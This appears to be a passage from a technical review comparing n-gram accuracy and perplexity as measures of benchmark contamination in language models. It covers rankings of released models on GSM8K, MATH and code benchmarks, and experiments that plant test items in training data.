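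Longer runs are noisier still, because fewer of them match. Mistral-7B's difference rises from 0.96 with five tokens to 7.64 with ten, which moves it from 22nd place to 17th. The standard error at ten tokens is about 5 points for a model with its accuracy.

Rounding has a similar effect on the low end of the perplexity ranking. The tables give perplexities to two decimals, and most of the percentages were evidently calculated from the rounded values. A change of 0.01 in a perplexity near 3.5 shifts the relative drop by about 0.3 percentage points. The thirteen low-scoring models all lie between −0.29 and −1.48.

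Some reversals are too large for sampling error to explain. Qwen-7B is 12.3 points ahead of Aquila2-7B by 5-gram accuracy but almost 50 points behind it by perplexity. The 12.3-point gap is more than three times its standard error. Phi-2's difference of 10.60 in 5-gram accuracy is about three standard errors above zero.

### Where the disagreement enters

The two scores rank the models much more similarly before paraphrases are involved. When models are ranked by their scores on the original training split, the correlation between the two rankings is 0.94 on GSM8K and 0.91 on MATH. Ranking them by the relative drop on the GSM8K training split lowers the correlation to 0.80, and subtracting the test split's relative drop lowers it only to 0.78. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from comparing the originals with paraphrases and expressing the gap as a percentage.

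High agreement between the raw scores is weak evidence about contamination, because a capable model should do better than a poor one on both even if it was never trained on GSM8K. Comparing against the paraphrase removes much of the effect of capability, but noise and the way each score works have more influence on the smaller signal that remains.

Even the raw scores can reverse, as they do for two models near the top of both lists:

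| Model | Perplexity, original | Perplexity, paraphrase | 5-gram accuracy, original | 5-gram accuracy, paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aquila2-34B | 1.50 | 2.81 | 37.2% | 17.0% |
| Qwen-1.8B | 1.57 | 2.10 | 61.3% | 29.0% |

Aquila2-34B has the lowest perplexity of all 31 models on the GSM8K training solutions, yet Qwen-1.8B matches far more of the text. On the paraphrases, Qwen-1.8B has the lower perplexity and also matches more text. The scores may disagree on the training set because Qwen-1.8B learned the questions as well as the solutions, and perplexity covers only the solutions. Another likely reason is the way Aquila2-34B ends its solutions.

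### Answer markers

Aquila2-34B consistently writes "The answer is" where GSM8K has its four hash signs. ChatGLM2-6B often writes "Answer:" followed by the command \boxed, which draws a frame around a result. Xu and colleagues infer that ChatGLM2-6B may have been trained on a rephrased or reformatted copy of GSM8K.

A single unfamiliar marker should affect few runs if the starting points are random, but the published counts suggest that the starting points are not random. Aquila2-34B matches 37% of its runs on the training split. With random, independent starting points, it would match at least four of the five runs in about 200 of the 3,000 items, but it does so in none. InternLM2-20B and Qwen-7B, which have similar accuracies, do so in one and six items respectively. Two of the five runs seem to fail almost every time.

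Evenly spaced starting points would explain this. One would always fall near the beginning of the question, where the model has almost nothing to go on, and one near the end of the solution, where the marker is. On MATH, which has no such marker, Aquila2-34B matches four runs in 1,611 training items but all five in only 26, as if just the opening attempt kept failing. If this reading is right, an unfamiliar marker can cost a model up to a fifth of all its attempts on GSM8K, or 20 percentage points, far more than it would with random placement. (Even spacing would also make the chance error somewhat smaller than the four points estimated above.)

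It also changes what the item counts mean. Xu and colleagues say the marker is why Aquila2-34B has no fully matched GSM8K items, compared with 223 for Qwen-1.8B. But of the 14 models for which they publish such counts, only Qwen-1.8B and Qwen-14B have any fully matched training items, and Qwen-14B has six. None of the 14 has any on the test split. Zero is the normal count on this benchmark, whether or not a model shows signs of exposure.

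Aquila2-34B's training data accidentally included the entire GSM8K test set, and Xu and colleagues use the model to show why leakage is hard to detect with n-gram accuracy. Its raw results on the test split support their point, as it ranks only eighth by 5-gram accuracy and fifth by perplexity. But its relative drop from the original test split to the paraphrase is the second largest of the 31 models under both scores, at 31.16% in 5-gram accuracy and 47.55% in perplexity. With the paraphrase for comparison, the exact-match score did reveal the leak despite the marker. The difference between the training and test drops hides part of the leak, because Aquila2-34B's drops on the training split are also large.

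For ChatGLM2-6B, too, the marker is a doubtful explanation for the change in rank. GPT-3.5 had instructions to keep the hash signs, so an unfamiliar marker costs matches on the paraphrase as well as on the original. Suppose ChatGLM2-6B had known the marker and had gained 10 percentage points on every version of the text:

| | Training split | Test split | Train-test difference |
|---|---|---|---|
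| Relative drop as measured | 24.5% | 10.8% | 13.7 |
| Relative drop with 10 more points everywhere | 17.6% | 7.3% | 10.3 |

The gap between original and paraphrase stays the same, but the accuracy it is divided by goes up, so the relative drops shrink. In this case the unfamiliar marker would have pushed ChatGLM2-6B up the 5-gram ranking, but the model actually ranks lower there than under perplexity. A marker can explain a low raw accuracy much more easily than a low train-test difference.

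The difference in text may matter more here. ChatGLM2-6B's perplexity is 2.52 on the training solutions and 3.86 on the paraphrases. Training the model to predict only the solutions, or pairing GSM8K's solutions with other questions, would lower its perplexity on the solutions without making the original questions much easier to reproduce. Checking whether either happened would require Zhipu AI's training data.

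On MATH, ChatGLM2-6B ranks eighteenth by 5-gram accuracy and last by perplexity. Its drops in perplexity are 24.76% on the training split and 25.68% on the test split, about twice those of Mistral-7B. The perplexity score subtracts one drop from the other, so they nearly cancel, as they would for a model trained on both splits or on a lot of similar material. Last place is therefore a less reliable sign of low exposure here than it would normally be.

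### The style of the reference set

The relative drop assumes that the original and paraphrased versions are about equally predictable to a model that has seen neither. They are not equally predictable to Phi-1.5, which has a perplexity of 4.17 on the original GSM8K training solutions and 3.76 on GPT-3.5's paraphrases, a relative drop of −9.83%. Phi-2's perplexity is also lower on the paraphrases, but only slightly, at 3.38 compared with 3.45 on the originals.

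Microsoft trained the Phi models largely on text written by other language models, so GPT-3.5's phrasing may resemble their training data more than the phrasing of GSM8K's human writers does. This cannot be the full explanation, because the base versions of InternLM2 also have lower perplexity on the paraphrases. InternLM2-7B-Base has perplexities of 4.62 on the original and 4.50 on the paraphrase, and the 20B version has 4.21 and 4.09. The difference could come from synthetic text in InternLM2's own training data, or GPT-3.5 may have replaced some unusual wording with more ordinary wording.

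Subtracting the test split should cancel the preference, and for Phi-1.5 it cancels most of it. The model's drop on the test split is −8.09%, which leaves a difference of −1.74. Phi-2 ranks last because its difference is slightly larger, at −2.03, on a benchmark where a 0.01 change in perplexity corresponds to 0.3 points.

Phi-2's twelfth place by 5-gram accuracy is better supported. The model matches 20.07% of runs in the original training split and 17.24% in the paraphrases, but on the test split the figures are almost equal, at 16.88% and 16.29%. Ten-token runs show a larger contrast, with a train-test difference of 20.65. Xu and colleagues warn that percentages are unreliable for Phi-2 because the underlying gaps are small. The 2.83-point gap on the training split is small, but still well outside the range of chance. If Phi-2's training data contained the GSM8K training questions with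 newly written solutions, matches in the questions would raise its n-gram accuracy, while its perplexity on the original solutions would be ordinary because it had not seen them. Nobody has tested this, and other explanations are possible.

The effect of the paraphrase also varies by benchmark. Mistral-7B's relative drop in perplexity is 0.31% on the GSM8K training split and 12.24% on the MATH one. Most low-scoring models show a similar increase. Mistral-7B's drop in 5-gram accuracy is nearly the same on both, at 6.21% and 5.68%. A 12% drop in perplexity is ordinary on MATH, but on GSM8K it would put a model clearly above the low-scoring group.

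Even two paraphrases generated from the same instructions can give different results. On the MATH training split, Mistral-7B matches 31.67% of runs in the original and 28.93%, 30.32% and 30.37% in the three reworded versions. The relative drop would be 8.7% using only the first version and 4.1% using only the third. The first version also gives the lowest match rate on the test split, so taking the difference between the splits removes most of the variation. The train-test difference would be −1.8, 0.9 or −0.6, depending on the version. The remaining variation would still be enough to move a model several places in the lower half of the MATH ranking.

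### Percentages, points and logarithms

Each gap so far is a percentage of the original score. Other reasonable measures rank the models differently. For perplexity, the natural alternative is the difference between logarithms, which measures how many nats per token the model gains from the original wording. For n-gram accuracy, it is the gap in percentage points. The next table gives train-test differences on GSM8K calculated both ways.

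| Model | Perplexity, % | Perplexity, nats per token | 5-gram accuracy, % | 5-gram accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aquila2-7B | 75.25 | 0.37 | 23.24 | 10.6 |
| InternLM2-20B | 67.77 | 0.44 | 29.11 | 13.8 |
| InternLM2-7B | 64.75 | 0.42 | 30.12 | 13.2 |
| Qwen-14B | 26.94 | 0.18 | 35.16 | 20.4 |
| Qwen-7B | 25.81 | 0.20 | 35.54 | 15.1 |
| Qwen-1.8B | 10.30 | 0.08 | 22.87 | 20.7 |

When the gap between original and paraphrase is measured in log perplexity instead of as a percentage, InternLM2-20B and InternLM2-7B overtake Aquila2-7B, which falls from first place to third. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so percentages exaggerate large gaps. On the training split, Aquila2-7B's perplexity is 2.19 on the original and 5.29 on the paraphrase. This gap is 0.88 nats per token, or 142% as a relative drop. A gap half as large, 0.44 nats, would be only 55%.

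The ranking changes more for 5-gram accuracy. When the drop is measured in percentage points instead of as a share of original accuracy, Qwen-1.8B moves from seventh place to first and Qwen-7B from first to third. Qwen-1.8B's accuracy is 32.2 points lower on the paraphrased training split than on the original, the largest drop of any model. It also has the highest original accuracy, so dividing by that accuracy shrinks its result the most.

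Logarithms are a better scale for perplexity than percentages because nats, unlike percentages, add up over a text. The choice is harder for accuracy because percentage points favour models that match a lot of text, while percentages can make a trivial gap look large when accuracy is low. A reversal that disappears under another sensible scale should not count as a finding about a model's training.

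### Does perplexity respond more to altered copies?

Xu and colleagues argue that the two scores rank models differently because n-gram accuracy requires exact matches, and so depends heavily on layout, while perplexity can reflect a model's adaptation to reworded or reformatted data. Their explanation is plausible and fits their main example, ChatGLM2-6B, which moves from ninth to fifth place.

Observing released models cannot confirm that a reformatted GSM8K caused the change in rank. ChatGLM2-6B's use of \boxed is weak evidence of reformatting, because \boxed also marks answers in MATH and in much other mathematical text. A model could have learned it there and used it for any word problem. The change in rank could also come from the scored text, the tokeniser or the use of percentages.

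Two pairs of models in the tables allow a partial check, because each pair consists of a model and a further-trained version of it. The Shanghai AI Laboratory continued training InternLM2-7B-Base on scientific and technical data, which Xu and colleagues suspect included GSM8K's training set, to make InternLM2-7B. Microsoft made Orca-2-7B from Meta's LLaMA2-7B. These are their results on the GSM8K training split:

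| Model | 5-gram accuracy, original | 5-gram accuracy, paraphrase | Perplexity, original | Perplexity, paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B-Base | 11.97% | 12.16% | 4.62 | 4.50 |
| InternLM2-7B | 34.76% | 17.73% | 1.74 | 3.30 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 15.43% | 14.50% | 3.59 | 3.63 |
| Orca-2-7B | 35.03% | 24.61% | 1.66 | 2.23 |

Further training improved both scores more on the original wording than on the paraphrase. If perplexity were especially responsive to adaptation, a larger share of its improvement should extend to the paraphrase than for 5-gram accuracy. The shares below are calculated from the logarithms of both scores, which makes them roughly comparable. For InternLM2-7B, the gain on the paraphrase is 32% of the gain on the original by perplexity and 35% by 5-gram accuracy. For Orca-2-7B, the shares are 63% and 65%.

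The two scores thus give nearly the same result, and under both, Orca-2-7B's gains extended to reworded text much more than InternLM2-7B's did. The comparison covers only two pairs, and it doesn't test reformatting because the paraphrases keep GSM8K's layout. Still, it is evidence against the idea that exact matching generally misses adaptation to reworded text. To learn how each score responds to an altered copy, researchers have to train a model on that copy and compare its scores before and after training.

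### Later comparisons on code

In *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?*, Ramos, Canelas and colleagues (2024) used both measures to score nine base models on the corrected files from five software bug benchmarks and on recent Java and Python projects that the models had probably not seen. Instead of perplexity they report its logarithm, the average negative log-likelihood, which ranks the models in the same order.

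On Defects4J, a widely used collection of Java bugs, the model rankings under the two raw scores correlate at about 0.91. Salesforce's older model CodeGen-multi is first under both, with a log-likelihood score of 0.15 (a perplexity of 1.16) and a 5-gram accuracy of 82%. Llama-3.1-70B has a better log-likelihood score than Mistral-7B (0.53 against 0.58) but a lower 5-gram accuracy (51% against 56%). Ramos and colleagues warn that different tokenisers make log-likelihoods incomparable across model families and complicate comparisons of 5-gram accuracy, so this reversal could occur without any difference in training data.

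The two rankings also correlate at about 0.85 on the new Java projects, where a leaked benchmark is very unlikely to explain the agreement. The nine models match an average of 47% of 5-grams in these files. That accuracy would be extraordinary for GSM8K, but it is normal for new Java code because code is repetitive.

In an example from Ramos and colleagues, Llama-3.1-70B produced the expected start of a function definition in a file from a Python benchmark, but put a line break after the opening bracket. The 5-gram counted as a miss, even though the program would run the same way. They recommend using both scores together with a search of known training data because such small differences can break a match.

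The choice of score can also change which benchmark looks most exposed. In the full results from Ramos and colleagues, Defects4J has the lowest negative log-likelihood for all but four models. CodeLlama, StarCoder 2 and Mistral-7B have slightly lower values on a C++ benchmark, and CodeGemma does on the new Python projects. By 5-gram accuracy, Defects4J is first or tied for first for these four models too. The log-likelihood differences are at most 0.03, but they contradict the paper's statement that Defects4J has the lowest value for every model.

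A smaller comparison shows larger reversals. *CodeMMLU* (Nguyen Manh, Phan Chau et al., 2024) introduced a multiple-choice test of programming knowledge and used the method of Xu and colleagues to check it for leakage. The paper scored four models on this test and on two older benchmarks, CodeScope and CodeApex.

| Model | CodeApex, perplexity | CodeApex, 5-gram accuracy | CodeMMLU, perplexity | CodeMMLU, 5-gram accuracy |
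|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 16.08 | 17.0% | 16.32 | 13.7% |
| DeepSeekCoder-7B | 9.39 | 16.8% | 57.36 | 14.2% |
| DeepSeekV2-Lite | 11.99 | 15.9% | 1,419.48 | 6.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 123.20 | 13.1% | 197.31 | 6.5% |

On CodeApex, Mistral-7B ranks first by 5-gram accuracy and third by perplexity. Its lead over DeepSeekCoder-7B is 0.2 points, which is less than the sampling error even if the test used all 2,056 CodeApex questions. On CodeMMLU, DeepSeekV2-Lite has seven times the perplexity of Llama-3.1-8B but nearly the same accuracy.

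A perplexity of 1,419 means that the correct token has a typical probability of about 0.07%, which is hard to reconcile with a model that completes 7% of five-token runs without an error. A few extremely improbable tokens probably dominate the result, or a few items do if Nguyen Manh and colleagues calculated perplexity item by item and averaged the results. They take the higher perplexities and lower accuracies as evidence that CodeMMLU is less exposed than the other benchmarks. The fall in accuracy supports this for DeepSeekV2-Lite and Llama-3.1-8B, but the size of the perplexities adds little support.

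In *XREPOTEST*, Le Quang, Cao Van and colleagues (2026) cite Xu and colleagues' method but report only perplexity, for two models on software tests in five programming languages. One of the models, Yi-Coder-9B, averages 9.10, compared with 5.44 on an older benchmark, TestGenEval, and they conclude that the risk of leakage is low. But Ruby, with a perplexity of 26.94, raises that average. The other four languages average 4.6, which is below the TestGenEval figure. An exact-match score could have shown whether the models reproduce any of those tests.

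Perplexity also did poorly at identifying leaked samples in *LessLeak-Bench* (2025), which labelled leaked samples in software benchmarks and ranked samples by perplexity. Leaked samples usually made up only 40% to 50% of those with the lowest perplexity. Among samples with perplexity above 10, where leaked text should be rare, StarCoder-7B had more leaked samples than clean ones. Raw perplexity reflects how ordinary a piece of code is as well as whether the model was trained on it.

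The newest work has moved towards testing for exact reproduction of whole test items. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) let four current base models keep writing after they had answered a question and checked whether they produced other items from the same test set. An item counted only if the question, its options or context, and the reference answer all matched. In this test, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base reproduced 6.7%. Complete items are much stronger evidence of verbatim recall than runs of five tokens, but there is no perplexity ranking to compare these results with.

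### Older and newer code reviews

The two scores can also rank the models the same way but the datasets differently. *CodeReviewQA* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a task in which a model revises code after reading a reviewer's comment. It compares an older collection of code reviews, CodeReviewer, with a newer one, CodeReview-New, whose reviews date from 2022 onwards. It also scores 900 selected reviews, almost all from the newer collection, in their original form and as multiple-choice questions.

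| Text | Llama-3.1-70B, perplexity | Llama-3.1-70B, 5-gram accuracy | Qwen2.5-72B, perplexity | Qwen2.5-72B, 5-gram accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older reviews | 4.1 | 28.1% | 3.6 | 30.7% |
| Newer reviews | 4.4 | 40.3% | 3.9 | 42.6% |
| Selected reviews, original form | 4.5 | 40.3% | 4.1 | 42.0% |
| Selected reviews, multiple choice | 6.0 | 25.1% | 5.4 | 26.8% |

Qwen2.5-72B has lower perplexity and higher accuracy in every row, so both scores rank the two models in the same order. For each model, however, the older reviews look more familiar by perplexity and the newer ones by 5-gram accuracy.

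Lin and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from when the models saw the reviews. The older reviews may have appeared often in the training data and shaped the models' general predictions, which would lower perplexity. The newer ones may have appeared late in training, leaving the models less time to forget their exact wording. This explanation is untested. They do not know when, or whether, either collection entered the training data, and they did not train a model on the reviews in different orders to see if the pattern appears.

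Differences between the texts themselves may be enough to explain the disagreement between the scores. Revised code usually repeats most of the code from before the review, which is already in the prompt. If the newer collection has longer passages to copy, 5-gram accuracy will rise without any recall from training. A few unusual comments or names could raise perplexity at the same time. Perplexity on the older reviews is only 7% lower (4.1 versus 4.4), although Lin and colleagues call it "far lower", whereas 5-gram accuracy is 12 points higher on the newer reviews. If tokens were independent, that 12-point rise would correspond to an increase from 78% to 83% in the share of tokens that are Llama-3.1-70B's first choice.

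The multiple-choice version has higher perplexity and lower accuracy, which Lin and colleagues take as evidence that the new format reduces the effects of contamination. But new questions and invented wrong answers would also make the text harder to predict for a model that had never seen the reviews. To separate the two effects, they would need to apply the same conversion to reviews written after the models were trained.

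## Experiments that train on exact copies of the test

Outsiders can't check whether a released model's suspicious score is right without access to the model's training data. Researchers get around this by adding some of a benchmark's questions to a model's training data themselves, holding back others, and comparing the model's scores on the two groups.

The comparison is most reliable when the items added to the training data are chosen at random. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hubble* that it is hard to tell whether a released model has memorised a sentence because the sentence is simple or because it was repeated in training. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and randomly assigned each planted text to appear between 0 and 256 times. Each group then has a similar mix of simple and difficult texts, so repetition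 explains the differences between groups. They also removed 7,540 documents that already matched planted texts, because otherwise some texts in the "zero copies" group would have had copies.

Another safeguard is a control run that is identical except that it leaves out the test items. In *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) planted four copies of each of 200 question-answering items and held back another 200. They repeated the training with five random seeds, each with a matching clean model. The clean models showed that the apparent trace left by planting only the answers was drift in the baseline.

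### Whole-text and answer-only training

To test their two scores, Xu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on 1,000 "seen" items for each benchmark and held out 1,000 "unseen" ones, with three paraphrases of each set for comparison. They trained on the seen items 20 times for GSM8K and 8 times for MATH.

Each experiment had two versions. In whole-text training, the loss covered both the question and the solution. In answer-only training, the model still received the question, but the loss covered only the solution. The table shows the relative drop on seen items from the original wording to the paraphrases.

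| Training | GSM8K, 5-gram accuracy | GSM8K, perplexity | MATH, 5-gram accuracy | MATH, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.56% | −0.31% | 7.67% | 12.45% |
| Whole text | 20.41% | 34.33% | 19.17% | 35.26% |
| Answer only | 17.88% | 41.22% | 18.09% | 37.91% |

Both models were trained on the same items the same number of times, yet the two scores rank them in opposite orders on both benchmarks. This is probably because the scores cover different text. N-gram accuracy includes the questions, which a model learns to predict only when it is trained on the whole text. Perplexity is measured on the solutions, which are the sole target of answer-only training.

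The perplexity gap on GSM8K is large, but the gaps in 5-gram accuracy are uncertain on their own. With five attempts on each of 1,000 items, each of these relative drops has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The raw accuracies are more informative. On seen items, whole-text training gives 50.62% on GSM8K and 51.28% on MATH, compared with 48.22% and 49.04% for answer-only training, and each gap is slightly more than twice its standard error.

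The two versions also differed in learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The rate was 25% higher for whole-text training on GSM8K and 15% higher on MATH. Larger steps could account for some of the extra matches, but they don't explain the perplexity result well, because the model trained with smaller steps did better there.

Subtracting the relative drop on unseen items gives a single order under both scores:

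| Training | GSM8K, 5-gram accuracy | GSM8K, perplexity | MATH, 5-gram accuracy | MATH, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.85 | −0.94 | −0.07 | 0.80 |
| Whole text | 8.44 | 15.34 | 8.23 | 20.04 |
| Answer only | 8.75 | 19.34 | 10.07 | 23.25 |

Xu and colleagues regard this consistent order as the most important evidence for their method. The evidence is convincing for perplexity but weak for 5-gram accuracy on GSM8K, where the two kinds of training are only 0.31 points apart. On that measure, the original model already has a difference of 4.85, about one standard error from zero. Twenty passes through the seen items raise that difference by only 3.9 points, which an evaluator could easily attribute to chance.

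Plain 5-gram accuracy separates seen from unseen items much better. After answer-only training, the model matched 48.22% of 5-grams in seen GSM8K items and 42.08% in unseen ones, a gap of about six standard errors. Before training, the figures were almost equal, at 17.06% and 16.62%. Noise in the paraphrase comparison hides part of this gap.

The experiment was meant to estimate an upper bound on the signal from contamination, but some released models exceed it. Qwen-7B's train-test difference in 5-gram accuracy on GSM8K is 35.54, four times the largest value in the experiment. Twenty passes over 1,000 items are therefore not an extreme case, and the results are not an upper bound.

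### Gains on items the model never saw

Training on the seen items also improved the scores on the unseen ones. These are the results for answer-only training on the original wording:

| Benchmark and score | Seen, before | Seen, after | Unseen, before | Unseen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 5-gram accuracy | 17.06% | 48.22% | 16.62% | 42.08% |
| GSM8K, perplexity | 3.25 | 1.31 | 3.20 | 1.60 |
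| MATH, 5-gram accuracy | 33.24% | 49.04% | 31.64% | 34.02% |
| MATH, perplexity | 2.41 | 1.53 | 2.49 | 2.32 |

On GSM8K, the model more than doubled its matches on problems that were not in its additional training data. This is adaptation, because the model could not have learned the wording of those problems from the 1,000 it trained on. Using the logarithms of the scores, the gain on unseen problems is 89% of the gain on seen problems by 5-gram accuracy and 76% by perplexity. On MATH, the shares are only 19% and 16%.

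The benchmark therefore matters much more than the choice of score. A model that has learned GSM8K's layout can fill in the annotated sums by copying from a few tokens earlier. MATH solutions vary more, and Mistral-7B predicted them fairly well to begin with. On both benchmarks, a slightly larger share of the gain extends to unseen items for 5-gram accuracy than for perplexity, so exact matching evidently responds to adaptation too.

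Adaptation also widens the gap between originals and paraphrases. The relative drop in perplexity on unseen GSM8K items rises from 0.63% to 21.88% after answer-only training, probably because training fits the model to the style of GSM8K's human writers more than to GPT-3.5's. Among the released models, a drop of 20.5% on the GSM8K training split was enough to place a model in the suspicious group. Mistral-7B exceeds that on problems it had not trained on. Qwen-7B's test-split drop of 16.25% could therefore come entirely from training on the other split. Aquila2-34B's 47.55% is more than twice the drop that adaptation alone produced in this experiment.

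### Low perplexity without repeated outputs

Exposure to test items can also have a clear effect on a model's probabilities and none on the text it generates. In *No Memorization, No Detection*, Omer Sela planted test items in the training data of three small Pythia models, with 70 million, 160 million and 410 million parameters. For GSM8K, the training set contained 300 ordinary problems plus 1, 5 or 10 copies of each of 100 planted problems. Sela left out another 100. The experiments on HumanEval and MATH had the same design.

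Sela also varied how many parameters the training could change. Full fine-tuning can change all of them. LoRA, a method that needs fewer computing resources, keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of added ones. For the 410-million-parameter model, the smaller LoRA setting trains 0.8 million parameters and the larger one trains 25 million.

The experiment compares perplexity with CDD, a test of whether a model keeps producing nearly the same answer to a problem. For each problem, the model writes one answer by greedy decoding and 50 by random sampling. CDD measures the share of sampled answers that differ from the greedy one by at most 5% of their tokens. A high share suggests that training has narrowed the model's output to one memorised text. The table shows each method's accuracy (guessing would give 0.50) in separating planted from held-back GSM8K items after three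 passes through the training data.

| Trainable part of Pythia-410M | Copies | Perplexity | CDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small LoRA | 1 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Small LoRA | 5 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Small LoRA | 10 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| Large LoRA | 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Large LoRA | 5 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| Large LoRA | 10 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Whole model | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Whole model | 5 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Whole model | 10 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

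With the large LoRA setting and five copies, perplexity separates the two groups perfectly, while CDD does little better than guessing. Sela calls this "learning without memorization". One planted problem asks how many crayons Martha has after losing half of her 18 and buying 20 more. With the small LoRA setting and ten copies, the model's solutions followed GSM8K's layout but gave 42 and 38 instead of 29. With all parameters trainable, the model reproduced the reference solution word for word in both greedy and sampled answers.

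More training can make up for low capacity. With ten copies, 20 passes at the small LoRA setting raise CDD's accuracy to 0.92, about the same as three passes at the large one. CDD is also more accurate on larger models, but only once there is enough training for outputs to converge. With three passes at the small setting, it does no better than chance on all three models.

Some of the lower accuracies for perplexity are weaker evidence than they appear, because Sela chose each cutoff to maximize accuracy on the same items it then sorted. With 100 planted and 100 held-back items, a score that couldn't tell the groups apart would still reach an accuracy of about 0.54 on average, and about 0.59 one time in twenty. The 0.58 for a single copy with the small LoRA setting is therefore not clear evidence of detection. HumanEval has only 32 items in each group, so chance could explain all three single-copy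 results there, which range from 0.53 to 0.64. The 0.75 on GSM8K is well above what chance would produce.

The main result is also supported by a comparison without cutoffs, which measures the probability that a random planted item looks more suspicious than a random held-back one. For Pythia-70M with ten copies and all parameters trainable, that probability is 1.00 for perplexity and 0.50 for CDD. Sela also repeated the small LoRA experiment on Pythia-410M with nine different splits of the data, and the result held, with average accuracies of 0.76 for perplexity and 0.50 for CDD.

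Like n-gram accuracy, CDD uses generated text and no probabilities, but it is much harder to trigger. Answers of up to 100 tokens, rather than a short run of tokens, must stay almost identical under random sampling, so an early difference can spoil the whole comparison. A model could easily match many more 5-grams after training and still not trigger CDD. The two methods in the experiment also cover different text, because Sela calculated perplexity on the prompts, while CDD compares answers.

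Sorting items within one model is also a different task from ranking models. Sela's comparison uses the same model for every item, so it avoids the differences in general ability and tokenisers that complicate a ranking.

### Exact reproduction after heavy exposure

Matching generated text can detect training on test questions as well as probabilities can when the model has seen the questions many times. Hidayat, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation*, selected 600 questions that a model had answered wrongly and given unusually low probability. They trained it on 300 of them for ten passes, then tried to distinguish those from the other 300. They did this for four models on MMLU, which covers 57 school and academic subjects, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage.

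Their version of the n-gram test has the model write out whole answer options and flags a question if at least one is close to the original. They compared it with tests that check whether the model assigns a higher probability to the original order of the options than to other orders. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged questions that had leaked with the share of leaked questions that the test found. A test that flagged every question would score 66.7.

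| Model | MMLU, n-gram test | MMLU, best option-order test | HellaSwag, n-gram test | HellaSwag, best option-order test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 88.2 | 86.6 | 99.8 | 94.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.9 | 82.7 | 96.0 | 87.9 |
| Gemma-7B | 82.9 | 85.1 | 100.0 | 96.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 84.3 | 100.0 | 96.8 |

The n-gram test comes first in five of the eight cases and is at most 2.2 points behind in the others. This doesn't contradict Sela's results, because most of these models are much larger than Sela's and ten passes give them more chance to memorise. An option-order test also uses probabilities differently from perplexity. Hidayat and colleagues made false alarms less likely than they would be on a whole benchmark by choosing only questions to which the models assigned low probability.

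### From one copy to thousands

One experiment shows most clearly how much exposure each signal needs, because it measured both the loss on reference solutions and the answers the models generated. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters from scratch. They added between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set to otherwise clean web text and trained a separate model for each combination of model size and number of copies.

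Training on a single copy of the test was enough to lower the loss. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a curve to the loss of the clean models and estimated that it would never fall below 3.594 nats per token (a perplexity of 36), however large the model. Almost all models trained on one copy had a loss below that level. With 316 copies, the estimated limit was 0.035 nats per token (a perplexity of 1.04).

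It took many more copies to change the generated answers than to change the loss. With up to ten copies, greedy decoding solved about as few problems as it did in the clean models, so an evaluator who looked only at the answers would have missed a leak that was clear from the loss. At around 100 copies, the share of correct answers jumped to near its maximum.

Exact 5-gram matches would probably begin to rise in between, since they require far less than a complete solution, but Schaeffer and colleagues did not measure them. The estimated limit is also an extrapolation from five small models. One copy of the test set makes up about 0.2% of the smallest model's training text, but it would be only about 0.00001% of the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3.

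The improvement in generated answers came almost entirely from recall. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the test problems but kept the numbers, the models solved no more than 0.04% of them, however many copies of the test they had trained on. They did no better when the wording stayed the same and the numbers changed. Models this small had little mathematical ability for the extra copies to improve.

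The gap between the two signals follows partly from how memorised text builds up over a solution. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the loss on the token at position t usually follows

loss at t ≈ E + A × t^(−α)

where E is the level at which the loss settles, A is the extra loss at the start and α determines how quickly that extra loss disappears. The model becomes surer of a solution as it goes along, because more of the text before each token identifies the problem. Runs that start late in a solution should therefore be easier to match than early ones.

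The sum of these losses determines the probability of producing the whole solution by sampling. If E is 0.05 nats, perplexity can be as low as 1.05, but a 200-token solution has a probability of at most about e^(−10), or one in 22,000. Sampling has a realistic chance of reproducing a long solution only if E is close to zero. If α is also above 1, the total loss nearly stops growing as solutions get longer, so the model can reproduce solutions of almost any length with roughly the same probability.

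Greedy decoding is less demanding than sampling. Raising the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, from 0 (greedy decoding) to 1 cut the share of solved problems by a factor of about 2 at low exposure and by up to 40 at high exposure. Part of CDD's disadvantage in Sela's experiment may therefore come from its sampled answers.

### How later training wears the signal away

The number of copies matters less if a model sees a lot of other text afterwards. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) inserted questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks 4, 12, 36 or 144 times into the training data of a 124-million-parameter model. They measured training length in multiples of the "Chinchilla" amount, a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter. The inserted questions all appeared between the first and second multiple.

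The loss on planted questions dropped well below the loss on held-back ones, then moved back towards it as training continued on fresh text. After one more multiple, or 2.5 billion tokens, the gap was much smaller but still visible, and accuracy remained higher on the planted questions at every number of copies. After five more multiples, the accuracy gap had gone, even for questions that had appeared 144 times. Fresh text was essential, because the gap in loss levelled off above zero when Bordt and colleagues instead repeated the same 100 million tokens.

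The gain from contamination also faded quickly in a larger model. Training a partly trained OLMo-7B on four copies of each of four benchmarks raised its accuracy by 17 percentage points on average. Continuing for 13% of its remaining training removed 87% of that gain. No significant gain remained on two of the benchmarks, and about 2 points remained on the other two.

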